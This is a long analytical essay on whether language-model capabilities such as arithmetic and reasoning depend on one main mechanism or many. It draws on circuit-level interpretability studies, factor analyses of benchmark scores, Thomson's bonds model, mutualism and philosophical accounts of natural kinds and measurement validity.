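The most prominent results seem to show that explanations account for less as abilities become broader, but the figures measure different things.

| What researchers studied | Main model | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | GPT-2 small | 87% | Gap between the names' logits that 26 heads preserve |
| Four arithmetic operations | Llama3-8B | 96% | Right answer's relative logit that the circuit preserves |
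| Addition using the helix | GPT-J | 75% | Performance kept when the formula supplies selected neurons' inputs |
| Varied prompts | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts on which the researchers found the graph satisfying |

The figures for the two circuits also measure the combined contribution of many parts, and any one part can contribute much less. Removing all the name movers reduced the gap between the names by 5 percent, and removing one type of arithmetic rule reduced accuracy on relevant problems by less than a third. Because parts overlap and back each other up, these reductions may understate what each part normally contributes, but they don't support the idea that one mechanism dominates even a narrow task.

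Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the method stays the same. The helix explains addition and subtraction better than multiplication, so it accounts for a smaller share of arithmetic as a whole than of addition alone. But broader tasks do not always depend on narrower mechanisms. In Merullo's experiment, logical reasoning depended less on specialised directions than arithmetic did.

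The size of the parts that researchers examine also affects whether an ability seems to rely on a few general mechanisms or many specialised ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of a task, but largely the same blocks appeared in the circuits for different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to another.

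Researchers' choice of tasks could make explanatory share appear to decline with breadth even if the two are unrelated. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. The arithmetic studies used numbers that fit in one token and drew their main conclusions from problems the models already solved. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J because its neurons are easier to interpret, although Llama3.1-8B was better at addition. Narrow tasks that resist explanation are less likely to lead to a paper, whereas researchers studying everything a model does cannot select only the parts that are easy to explain. A fairer test would sample narrow and broad tasks without regard to how easy they look, include the model's mistakes, and use the same measure of explanatory share for every task.

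Most of these studies also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of 2026. Nikankin's team found similar results in a model with 70 billion parameters and in smaller ones. But in the smallest of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head had similar effects on learning from examples, while in the larger ones function-vector heads mattered much more. The main mechanism behind an ability in a small model may therefore play only a minor role in a large one.

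## Why do test scores rise together if the skills behind them are separate?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to require different skills. This looks hard to reconcile with the finding that even a narrow task like arithmetic depends on many overlapping mechanisms. Psychologists have debated the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explains why scores on different mental tests correlate.

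### How closely the scores agree

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden dimensions that could explain the correlations among many tests. Principal component analysis summarises scores in a similar way. If one dimension accounts for much of the variation the tests share, researchers call it a general factor.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors that together explained 82 percent of the variation in scores, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models and found a strong general factor. Their tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational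 Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar main component, which rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each model family. They used components like this one to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

Several studies extend the result to other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed difficult reasoning tasks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in six domains. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 that includes tests of professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed sets of well-known benchmarks.

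| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
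| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These percentages add less information to the average correlation than they seem to. If every pair of *m* tests correlates at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*. Zhu's 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.79, which gives 81 percent, almost exactly what the analysis found. A large first component means that the tests rank models similarly, but it doesn't explain why.

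The number of factors also depends on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) kept eight factors for 60 models and 44 tasks, while the rule Zhu chose in advance kept one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension and places scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured only about half the variation. A second component, of borderline significance, was higher for models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

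Test scores rise together partly because the models being compared differ enormously in size and training. Similarly, a psychologist who tested four-year-olds and adults together would find that nearly all abilities correlate strongly. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to correlate more for this reason. When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, and the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no fall.

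Neither adjustment fully removes differences in how much the models have learned, since models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different data. *AGC-Bench* has the same problem. It still found a creativity factor after removing the effect of one reasoning test, but a single test is a poor measure of everything a model has learned.

### One dimension without a shared mechanism

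The strict quantization model predicts a general dimension in test scores even if no two skills share a mechanism. Under QH2, all networks learn the same quanta in the same order, so they differ only in how many they have learned. If one model scores higher than another on one test, it therefore can't score lower than that model on any other test.

Suppose there are ten quanta, and three models have learned the first 3, 6 and 9 of them. One test has one question for each of quanta 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the models score 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. Another test has one question for each of quanta 2, 5 and 8, so the models score 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though the tests share no quanta.

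The correlation is perfect partly because of the three sizes chosen. It is 0.91 across all eleven possible models, from one that has learned none of the ten quanta to one that has learned them all. It would be lower still if the tests differed in difficulty. A test of quanta 1 to 3 and a test of quanta 8 to 10 correlate at 0.31 across the eleven models, because models get full marks on the first before they score above zero on the second. Factor analysis usually assumes straight-line relationships, so it may produce more than one factor here, even though the models differ only in the number of quanta learned.

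Kearns's preferred analysis has a pattern of this kind. One factor improves earliest as models grow and covers tasks such as counting objects. A second improves later and covers tasks such as detecting sarcasm. A third appears mostly in the largest models and covers problems with many steps. Tests that draw on successive stretches of the Q Sequence would produce much the same result. Kearns interprets the factors as separate capabilities. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Kearns had already transformed the scores to allow for a curved relationship between model size and accuracy.

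Real scores correlate less strongly than the strict model requires. In Kearns's data, scores on a sports task and a logic puzzle called Web of Lies had a correlation of 0.11 across 4,395 models. Both tasks offer two possible answers, so guessing may partly explain the low correlation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge.

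A much weaker tendency than a fixed order would still produce a strong general factor. Suppose each of two tests requires 50 quanta, none of them shared, and that having learned one quantum says little about whether a model has learned any other, so that each pair correlates at only 0.05 across models. If *m* is the number of quanta per test and *c* is this correlation, the two test scores correlate at

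*mc* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*)

which is 0.72 here, close to the average that Ilić and Gignac found. Adding up many quanta averages out the chance differences between them, while the slight tendency for some models to have learned more of everything accumulates.

### Thomson's sampling theory

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson found another way for tests to correlate without a general ability. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to create artificial test scores. Some throws counted towards several tests, but none counted towards all of them. The correlations still had the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence of general ability. Thomson concluded that Spearman's data were equally consistent with the presence or absence of a general factor.

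Thomson's theory supposes that the mind has a large number, *N*, of independent elements, later known as bonds. Each test draws on a random selection, and a person's score is the sum of the elements selected. If each element has a variance of 1 and two tests use fractions *s* and *t* of them, the scores have variances of *sN* and *tN*. The tests share about *stN* elements, which is also their covariance. Their correlation is therefore

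*stN* / √(*sN* × *tN*) = √(*st*)

This correlation is the product of √*s* and √*t*. A single general factor would produce the same correlation if it correlated at √*s* with the first test and √*t* with the second. For example, three tests that use 64, 36 and 25 percent of the elements correlate with one another at 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Three tests that correlate with a single general ability at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 have the same correlations with one another, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

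Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived and modernized the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, says that the bonds model and Spearman's model are statistically indistinguishable but have radically different implications for how the brain works. Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson's theory merely restates Spearman's from another starting point, and notes that Thomson did not claim it described the mind accurately. The objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can look inside them for the elements the theory proposes.

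Random overlap is unlikely to be the main reason language models' test scores rise together, though. If the overlap were random, two tests would correlate at 0.73 only if each drew on about 73 percent of all the elements. That is hard to believe for tests as different as school algebra and European history if most of a model's knowledge lies in a long tail.

An element also contributes to a correlation only if some models have it and others don't. Practically every model on a modern leaderboard has induction heads, so they can't help explain why some models score higher than others across benchmarks, even though many tasks may depend on them. We therefore can't tell from a general factor which mechanisms the tests share.

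### Abilities that help one another grow

In both explanations so far, learning one skill has no effect on learning another. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities correlate because each helps others develop, a process it calls mutualism. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges a child's vocabulary.

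In a simple version of their model, each ability has a limit of its own, *K*<sub>*i*</sub>, and these limits are unrelated to one another. The other abilities raise the level it finally reaches:

*x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *K*<sub>*i*</sub> + *c* × (the sum of the other abilities' final levels)

where *c* measures how much they help. With two abilities and a *c* of 0.3, the final levels correlate at 0.55 across people, although the limits were uncorrelated. With twelve abilities, a *c* of only 0.07 produces a correlation of 0.63, because each ability receives help from eleven others that have themselves received help. The general factor in this case is a result of development, and no element has to be common to all the tests.

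Something similar happens in language models when learning one skill makes another easier to learn, as with the prerequisites described earlier. But mutualism requires abilities to help each other, and a prerequisite usually helps in only one direction.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on apparently unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but scores rise together because customers want models to improve at everything. The quantization model describes a third possibility, in which the skills are separate but a larger model trained on more text learns them all without developers having to work on each one.

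For example, a developer could distinguish between these explanations by replacing all the chemistry text in a model's training data with the same amount of other text and seeing which scores change.

| Explanation | Expected effect of removing chemistry |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Little or no effect specific to chemistry, apart from missing facts |
| Separate quanta learned with scale | Lower chemistry scores and little change elsewhere |
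| Tests that draw on overlapping elements | Lower scores on other tests that use elements learned mainly from chemistry text |
| Abilities that help one another | Lower scores also on tests that use no chemistry, if learning chemistry had made their skills easier to learn |

Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents relevant to particular factual questions and confirmed that removing text lowers scores on the facts it contained. The explanations differ mainly in what should happen on other tests, including tests of skills that rely little on factual recall.

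Adding text is a similar experiment. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects training documents that resemble benchmark questions, by default keeping the best-matching tenth of the text. Better results on the targeted benchmarks are compatible with all four explanations. A more informative test would compare how much equal amounts of matched and ordinary text improve unrelated benchmarks.

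The Claude models are weak evidence that such gains are limited. Epoch AI argues that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and that this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component behind this comparison was barely distinguishable from noise, and the models that scored highest on it date from 2024 and 2025. As a better test, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that developers have not trained for and checking whether it still correlates with general capability. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual, because they can't see the training data.

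Another approach is to compare models with equal loss. Under the strict quantization model, such models have learned the same quanta and should get the same score on every test. Burnell's team provides the nearest comparison. GPT-J and one of the OPT models, neither of them instruction-tuned, had similar scores for language modelling, at 1.11 and 0.97 standard deviations above average. But in comprehension, GPT-J was 0.65 standard deviations below average, while the OPT model was 0.50 above.

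That is evidence against a single order of learning, but it isn't strong. One of the language modelling tests used text from the Pile, the dataset GPT-J was trained on, so GPT-J's score probably overstates how well it predicts text in general. The factor analysis also fitted the data poorly, partly because it covered only 29 models. A better comparison would be to train models from the same starting point on different mixtures of text, stop each at the same loss on a neutral sample, and then test a wide range of skills.

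Models can have different score profiles without having learned different skills, because some have had more practice with a particular kind of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of mathematical word problems. The rankings differed considerably at first but became much more alike after every model received comparable preparation for the task. Researchers should therefore give models similar practice before comparing their profiles.

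There may also be a statistical test that requires no new models. If a few factors determine the scores on many tests, each model's expected scores must lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* tentatively suggests that Thomson's theory doesn't restrict expected scores in this way when there are more elements than tests. Noise in the scores would make the difference hard to detect.

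### What a benchmark score estimates

If a benchmark's questions are a random sample of the tasks in some domain, and each question requires one quantum, the score estimates the share of those tasks for which the model has the right quantum. Like an opinion poll result, the score has a margin of error, which is about 2.6 percentage points for a score of 90 percent on 500 questions. That margin applies only to the mix of tasks the questions were drawn from.

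When use frequencies have a long tail, a model's score depends heavily on the mix of quanta a test requires. Suppose use frequencies within a domain follow the power law with an α of 0.35, and a model has learned the 420 most common quanta. It will score 90 percent on a test whose questions require each quantum as often as ordinary use does, but 4 percent on a test that samples evenly from the 10,000 most common quanta. The first score estimates how often the model will succeed in ordinary use, and the second estimates what share of those 10,000 quanta it has learned.

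Even a benchmark of randomly sampled tasks is a poor test of any one rare skill. If one task in 10,000 requires the skill, there is a 95 percent chance that none of 500 questions will test it. A model that lacks the skill could therefore score well and still be useless to someone who needs it every day.

To draw conclusions about skills that a test didn't sample, we have to rely on the correlations between skills across models. Zhu predicted each of four professional and agentic benchmarks from the other 11 tests on the leaderboard. The models' average score on the other tests accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and using three factors raised this to 81 percent. A general score therefore predicts a good deal about tests it doesn't include, although the other 11 always included the remaining three professional and agentic benchmarks. The improvement from adding factors depended on the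 statistical method. With methods based on decision trees, adding factors made the predictions worse.

Such predictions can fail when a developer trains for the test. In the ten-quanta example, a model that has learned the first six quanta scores 2/4 on the first test. If its developer then teaches it quanta 7 and 10 directly, it scores 4/4. A tester who assumes the usual order will conclude that the model has learned all ten quanta and predict 3/3 on the second test, but it still scores 2/3.

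Overall scores are also less reliable for choosing between two similar models. Much of the correlation comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, so it may be of little use in predicting which of two recent models is better at a particular job. Maimon and colleagues describe two models with nearly equal ratings from human users, 1322 and 1316, but markedly different strengths across the eight factors. Someone who needs one of those strengths would do better to test it directly than to rely on the overall rating.

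## Must a capability have one main mechanism to be real?

A general score can predict how a model will do on a new test without measuring an ability that the model has. A sceptic about broad capabilities could argue as follows:

1. A capability construct is vindicated, meaning that we have good grounds for treating it as a real property of a model, only if one mechanism accounts for most of the behaviour the construct covers.
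2. If the quantization model is right, no single mechanism accounts for most of the behaviour that a broad construct such as "reasoning" covers.
3. So if the quantization model is right, broad capability constructs are not vindicated.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject either the one-mechanism standard in step 1 or the many-parts claim in step 2. The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a construct can lack vindication without being false.

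The number of mechanisms behind a capability is a poor guide to whether success will carry over to new problems, which is what matters here. Requiring one mechanism is attractive because a tester who has seen a single general procedure work on 500 sums has good reason to expect it to work again. If the model has instead memorised 500 separate answers, its successes are no evidence about the next sum. But a single lookup table is no help with new sums either, and several backup routes to the same answer may make the next success more likely.

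### Attributes that cause scores

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defend a realist view of psychological measurement. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations between tests are not enough to meet this standard, but the standard doesn't limit how many mechanisms an attribute may involve.

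In the quantization model, the attribute behind arithmetic scores might be the number of arithmetic quanta a model has learned. Whether that number causes the scores depends on the test. Suppose a model has learned the first six quanta and takes the earlier test of quanta 1, 4, 7 and 10. Teaching it quantum 8 raises the count but not the score, while teaching it quantum 7 raises both. The score depends on which quanta the model has learned, so the count is only a proxy. On a long test that samples all ten quanta equally, either addition raises the expected score by a tenth of the maximum. A realist can therefore accept an attribute with many parts, provided the test covers them evenly enough for the score to depend on how many the model has learned.

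The one-mechanism standard also confuses explaining why models differ in performance with explaining how any one model performs a task. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a statistical model of differences between people can support causal claims about those differences, but not about what happens within any one person. Likewise, if every language model on a leaderboard can read numerals, an arithmetic test doesn't measure that skill, even though every score depends on it.

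### When should we split a category?

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is organised, can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because something causes them to. In *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Onishi and Serpico (2021) explain that Boyd used "mechanism" loosely for this cause, which could be single or multiple, and inside or outside the thing itself.

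On this view, arithmetic could be a real capability if models that add well also tend to subtract and multiply well for some stable reason. The reason might lie outside the model, for example in textbooks that teach these operations together. In that case, the three abilities might not go together in a model trained on very different text.

A stricter version of the theory supports the sceptic. It requires us to split a category whenever different mechanisms produce it, and to merge categories that share a mechanism. In Onishi and Serpico's example, schizophrenia should be split into two disorders if two kinds of mechanism turn out to underlie it. This makes sense in medicine, where patients with the same symptoms but different underlying problems may need different treatments. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that a disease's symptoms, prognosis and response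 to treatment tend to go together because a mechanism, its pathophysiology, connects them.

The splitting rule has no obvious stopping point for arithmetic. Each operation has many important neurons of its own, so the splitting rule would first divide arithmetic into four capabilities, then divide each of those by type of rule, and perhaps by individual neuron.

Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), argues that convention always plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind and where one mechanism ends. Onishi and Serpico divide the problem into three, and each has a counterpart in language models:

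- The boundary of a mechanism can be unclear. The 26-head circuit for choosing between two names needs MLP blocks that its discoverers left out of the description.
- The right level of detail can be unclear. "Adding angles on a circle" describes in one phrase what a neuron-by-neuron account would describe as hundreds of parts.
- Causes and clusters may not pair off. Different routes of HIV infection lead to the same symptoms, whereas syphilis can cause different ones in different patients. Similarly, induction heads contribute to several tasks, and one task may draw on several kinds of head.

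Some philosophers try to avoid these problems by loosening the theory. Muhammad Ali Khalidi replaces mechanisms with networks of causes, and Matthew Slater drops the causes and requires only that the cluster be stable. Onishi and Serpico reply that human interests still affect how we draw Khalidi's networks, and that Slater's version can't account for inferences that depend on what underlies the cluster. Their second point matters for benchmarks. Scores that have risen together for years form a stable cluster, but we need to know why they rose together to judge whether they will keep doing so after developers change how they train models.

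A category can depend on human interests without being arbitrary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and explain it by ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

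Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise treat the choice of what to study (neurons, circuits or something larger) as a hypothesis to test. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that implement it change. A sceptic who counts components could therefore find many mechanisms where someone who counts algorithms would find one.

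### Abilities as dispositions

A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, whatever arrangement of molecules makes it so. Philosophers have often analysed abilities similarly. Roughly, someone can do something if they would succeed if they tried.

To apply this to a language model, we need a substitute for trying. One option is to consider only answers that are best explained as attempts at the task. The model then has the ability if those answers are reliably right under some suitable prompt and settings. For example, when a model answers 57 to "41 + 16", we can check whether the answer changes when we change 41 to 42, and whether it stays the same when we replace the plus sign with the word "plus". If the model passes many such checks on unfamiliar sums, luck and memorisation are poor explanations of its success.

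On this account, an ability can have any number of mechanisms. The mechanisms still matter, because they determine what the model would do in untested cases. The account works less well for "reasoning" than for addition. We know which changes to a sum should change the answer and what range of sums a calculator should handle, but we haven't agreed on the equivalents for reasoning.

Instrumentalists treat a construct as a tool for summarising and predicting results, which needs no real attribute behind it. On this view, predicting Zhu's professional and agentic benchmarks would be enough to justify using the average score. Borsboom and colleagues object that statistical models with hidden variables can't be interpreted consistently unless those variables exist.

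Instrumentalism also has a practical weakness, because predictions based on a test score can fail when a developer has trained the model to do well on that test. To anticipate this, an instrumentalist has to ask what produced the score, as a realist would.

### The comparison with height

Michaud and colleagues took the word "polygenic" from genetics, where human height is a clear counterexample to the one-mechanism standard. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) analysed data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height. Together these variants accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, or an average of roughly 0.003 percent each. People still regard height as a real trait that a tape measure can measure.

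A single gene can still have a large effect. One altered copy of the gene FGFR3 causes achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, but such alterations explain almost none of the variation in height across the population. Similarly, damage to one mechanism could ruin a model's arithmetic even if that mechanism explains none of the variation in arithmetic ability among ordinary models.

The variants that Yengo's team found predicted height much less well in people of other ancestries, accounting for only 10 to 20 percent of the variation, although a tape measure works equally well for everyone. If the comparison holds, a list of mechanisms from one family of language models might predict little about another family, even if the same test is valid for both.

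But height is a physical quantity with a unit, and "reasoning" is not. We can measure a person's height without any theory of what caused it, and if two tape measures give different results for the same person, at least one is wrong. Two reasoning tests that rank models differently may both be sound, because one contains more logic puzzles and the other more planning problems. Reasoning is more like the cost of living. Prices really do rise and fall, but combining them into one figure requires someone to decide how much weight to give bread and rent.

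The parts of reasoning may also combine differently from the genetic variants that affect height. Those variants mostly add to or subtract from height independently, whereas one wrong step can spoil a chain of reasoning. A model that gets each of ten necessary steps right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, solves 60 percent of problems. If its success rate on one of those steps falls to 50 percent, it solves 32 percent.

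Height therefore shows that a measurable trait can lack a main cause. Whether "reasoning" is such a trait needs separate evidence.

### Understanding that rests on many mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) ask whether models can understand something when many mechanisms contribute to their answers. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, such as the principle that unites a set of facts.

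One of their examples is the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network adds numbers by adding angles, as GPT-J appears to do, but one circle is not precise enough. If going around it once takes 113 steps, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 99.8 percent as high as 13. On a circle that turns 40 times as fast, 12 and 14 score below zero, but 30 scores 99 percent as high as 13. The network combines five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

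Beckmann and Queloz count this as understanding a principle, because the network can add pairs of numbers it never saw in training. If a capability must have one main mechanism, the verdict depends on whether we count one algorithm or five circles, which seems irrelevant to whether the network understands how this kind of addition works.

Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in quality and mostly work in parallel. They cite Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It represents the state of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. But it also uses rules of thumb for particular situations, and it seems to rely less on the represented board near the end of a game.

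Sometimes the mechanisms conflict. When a model judges whether a conclusion follows from two premises, one circuit responds to the argument's logical form while other mechanisms respond to whether its content is plausible. These other mechanisms can outweigh the circuit, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible content. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such a mixture is compatible with understanding but gives us less reason to trust a model, because we can't tell from its success on many tasks whether it is using sound principles or shallow shortcuts. They add that people also use shortcuts but can override them.

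The examples suggest that conflict between mechanisms is a bigger problem than their number. All five circles support the same answer, but logical form and plausibility can support different ones. If the two agree on 95 percent of a test's questions, a model that judges only by plausibility will score 95 percent. A tester can expose this by adding questions on which the two disagree. Much of the evidence comes from models that answer immediately, and a model that first reasons at length may catch some of these mistakes.

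### How secure is the many-parts claim?

The quantization model doesn't imply that capabilities consist of many small mechanisms. Under the usual estimates of α, no single quantum provides half of the achievable improvement on text as a whole, but one quantum can still account for most of a particular capability. The model also doesn't specify which quanta an ability such as reasoning uses.

The claim also depends on how we divide mechanisms. If α is 0.35, the four most common quanta together provide 51 percent of the improvement, so if we count them as one mechanism, text as a whole has a main mechanism. If we instead split every quantum into ten equal parts, no part provides more than 3 percent.

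How broadly the capability is defined matters just as much. Suppose a mechanism accounts for 60 percent of a model's success at addition and contributes nothing to subtraction, multiplication or division. If the four operations contribute equally to the model's success at arithmetic, the mechanism accounts for 15 percent of that success.

A sceptic could argue from studies of real models instead of the quantization model. In these studies, removing all the name mover heads or one type of arithmetic rule left much of the model's ability at the task intact. These results make it plausible that many broad abilities have no main mechanism, at least when researchers divide networks into fairly small parts.

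But this defence of the many-parts claim weakens the one-mechanism standard. If a capability were real only when one mechanism provided most of it, whether arithmetic was real could depend on whether a researcher counted two groups of neurons as one mechanism or two, even though the model and its behaviour stayed the same.

### Evidence that the parts belong together

Even if a capability can be real without one main mechanism, we still need evidence that its parts belong together. We could average the scores from a test of spelling, chess and French geography, but that wouldn't make them a single ability.

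Intervening on the parts of a mechanism can help show whether they belong to one system. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay period. The two sides were therefore partly redundant parts of one system, and each could restore the other's activity.

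Similar experiments on language models can support treating a construct as one ability or splitting it. Naganna's team repaired nearly all failures in addition by copying the activity of shared neurons, which is a good reason to treat addition in symbols, word problems and code as one ability. However, after Merullo's team edited a model, it could still set out a word problem correctly but not add up the answer. A score for "mathematical reasoning" on such problems combines at least two abilities, and a model can lose one but keep the other.

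Interventions need careful interpretation because the rest of a network may compensate for the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, which later quantities should change when the component is disturbed, and which should stay the same. If those predictions hold, they are much stronger evidence than a fall in the overall score.

Transfer is another source of evidence. A developer could train one copy of a model on logic puzzles and another copy, for the same amount, on something unrelated, then test both on logic puzzles, planning and scientific inference. If reasoning is one ability, the first copy should improve more on all three. Both copies would also need practice with the answer formats, since familiarity with a format can look like transfer.

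A trait can be real without transfer between its parts. Surgery can make someone taller by lengthening their legs without changing their trunk, but height is still one trait because we define it as a total distance. Reasoning has no such definition, so it matters more whether its parts develop together.

A construct should also predict results on tasks that nobody used to define it. A reasoning score should improve on predictions based on a model's general score, including for models trained in unusual ways. Correlating with success on a new task isn't enough, because almost any benchmark score does that. Without that improvement, testers may still find the general score useful, but they have little evidence of a distinct reasoning ability.

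The case for such a construct would be weaker if the ranking of models changed whenever testers altered the mix of questions, if training on one part left the others unchanged or made them worse, or if interventions repeatedly affected some parts but not others.

In-context learning has turned out to include two abilities, using earlier text to improve predictions and learning a task from examples, which depend mainly on different attention heads in larger models. Both may be real, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can learn a task from examples has to measure that directly rather than infer it from how much earlier text lowers the loss.
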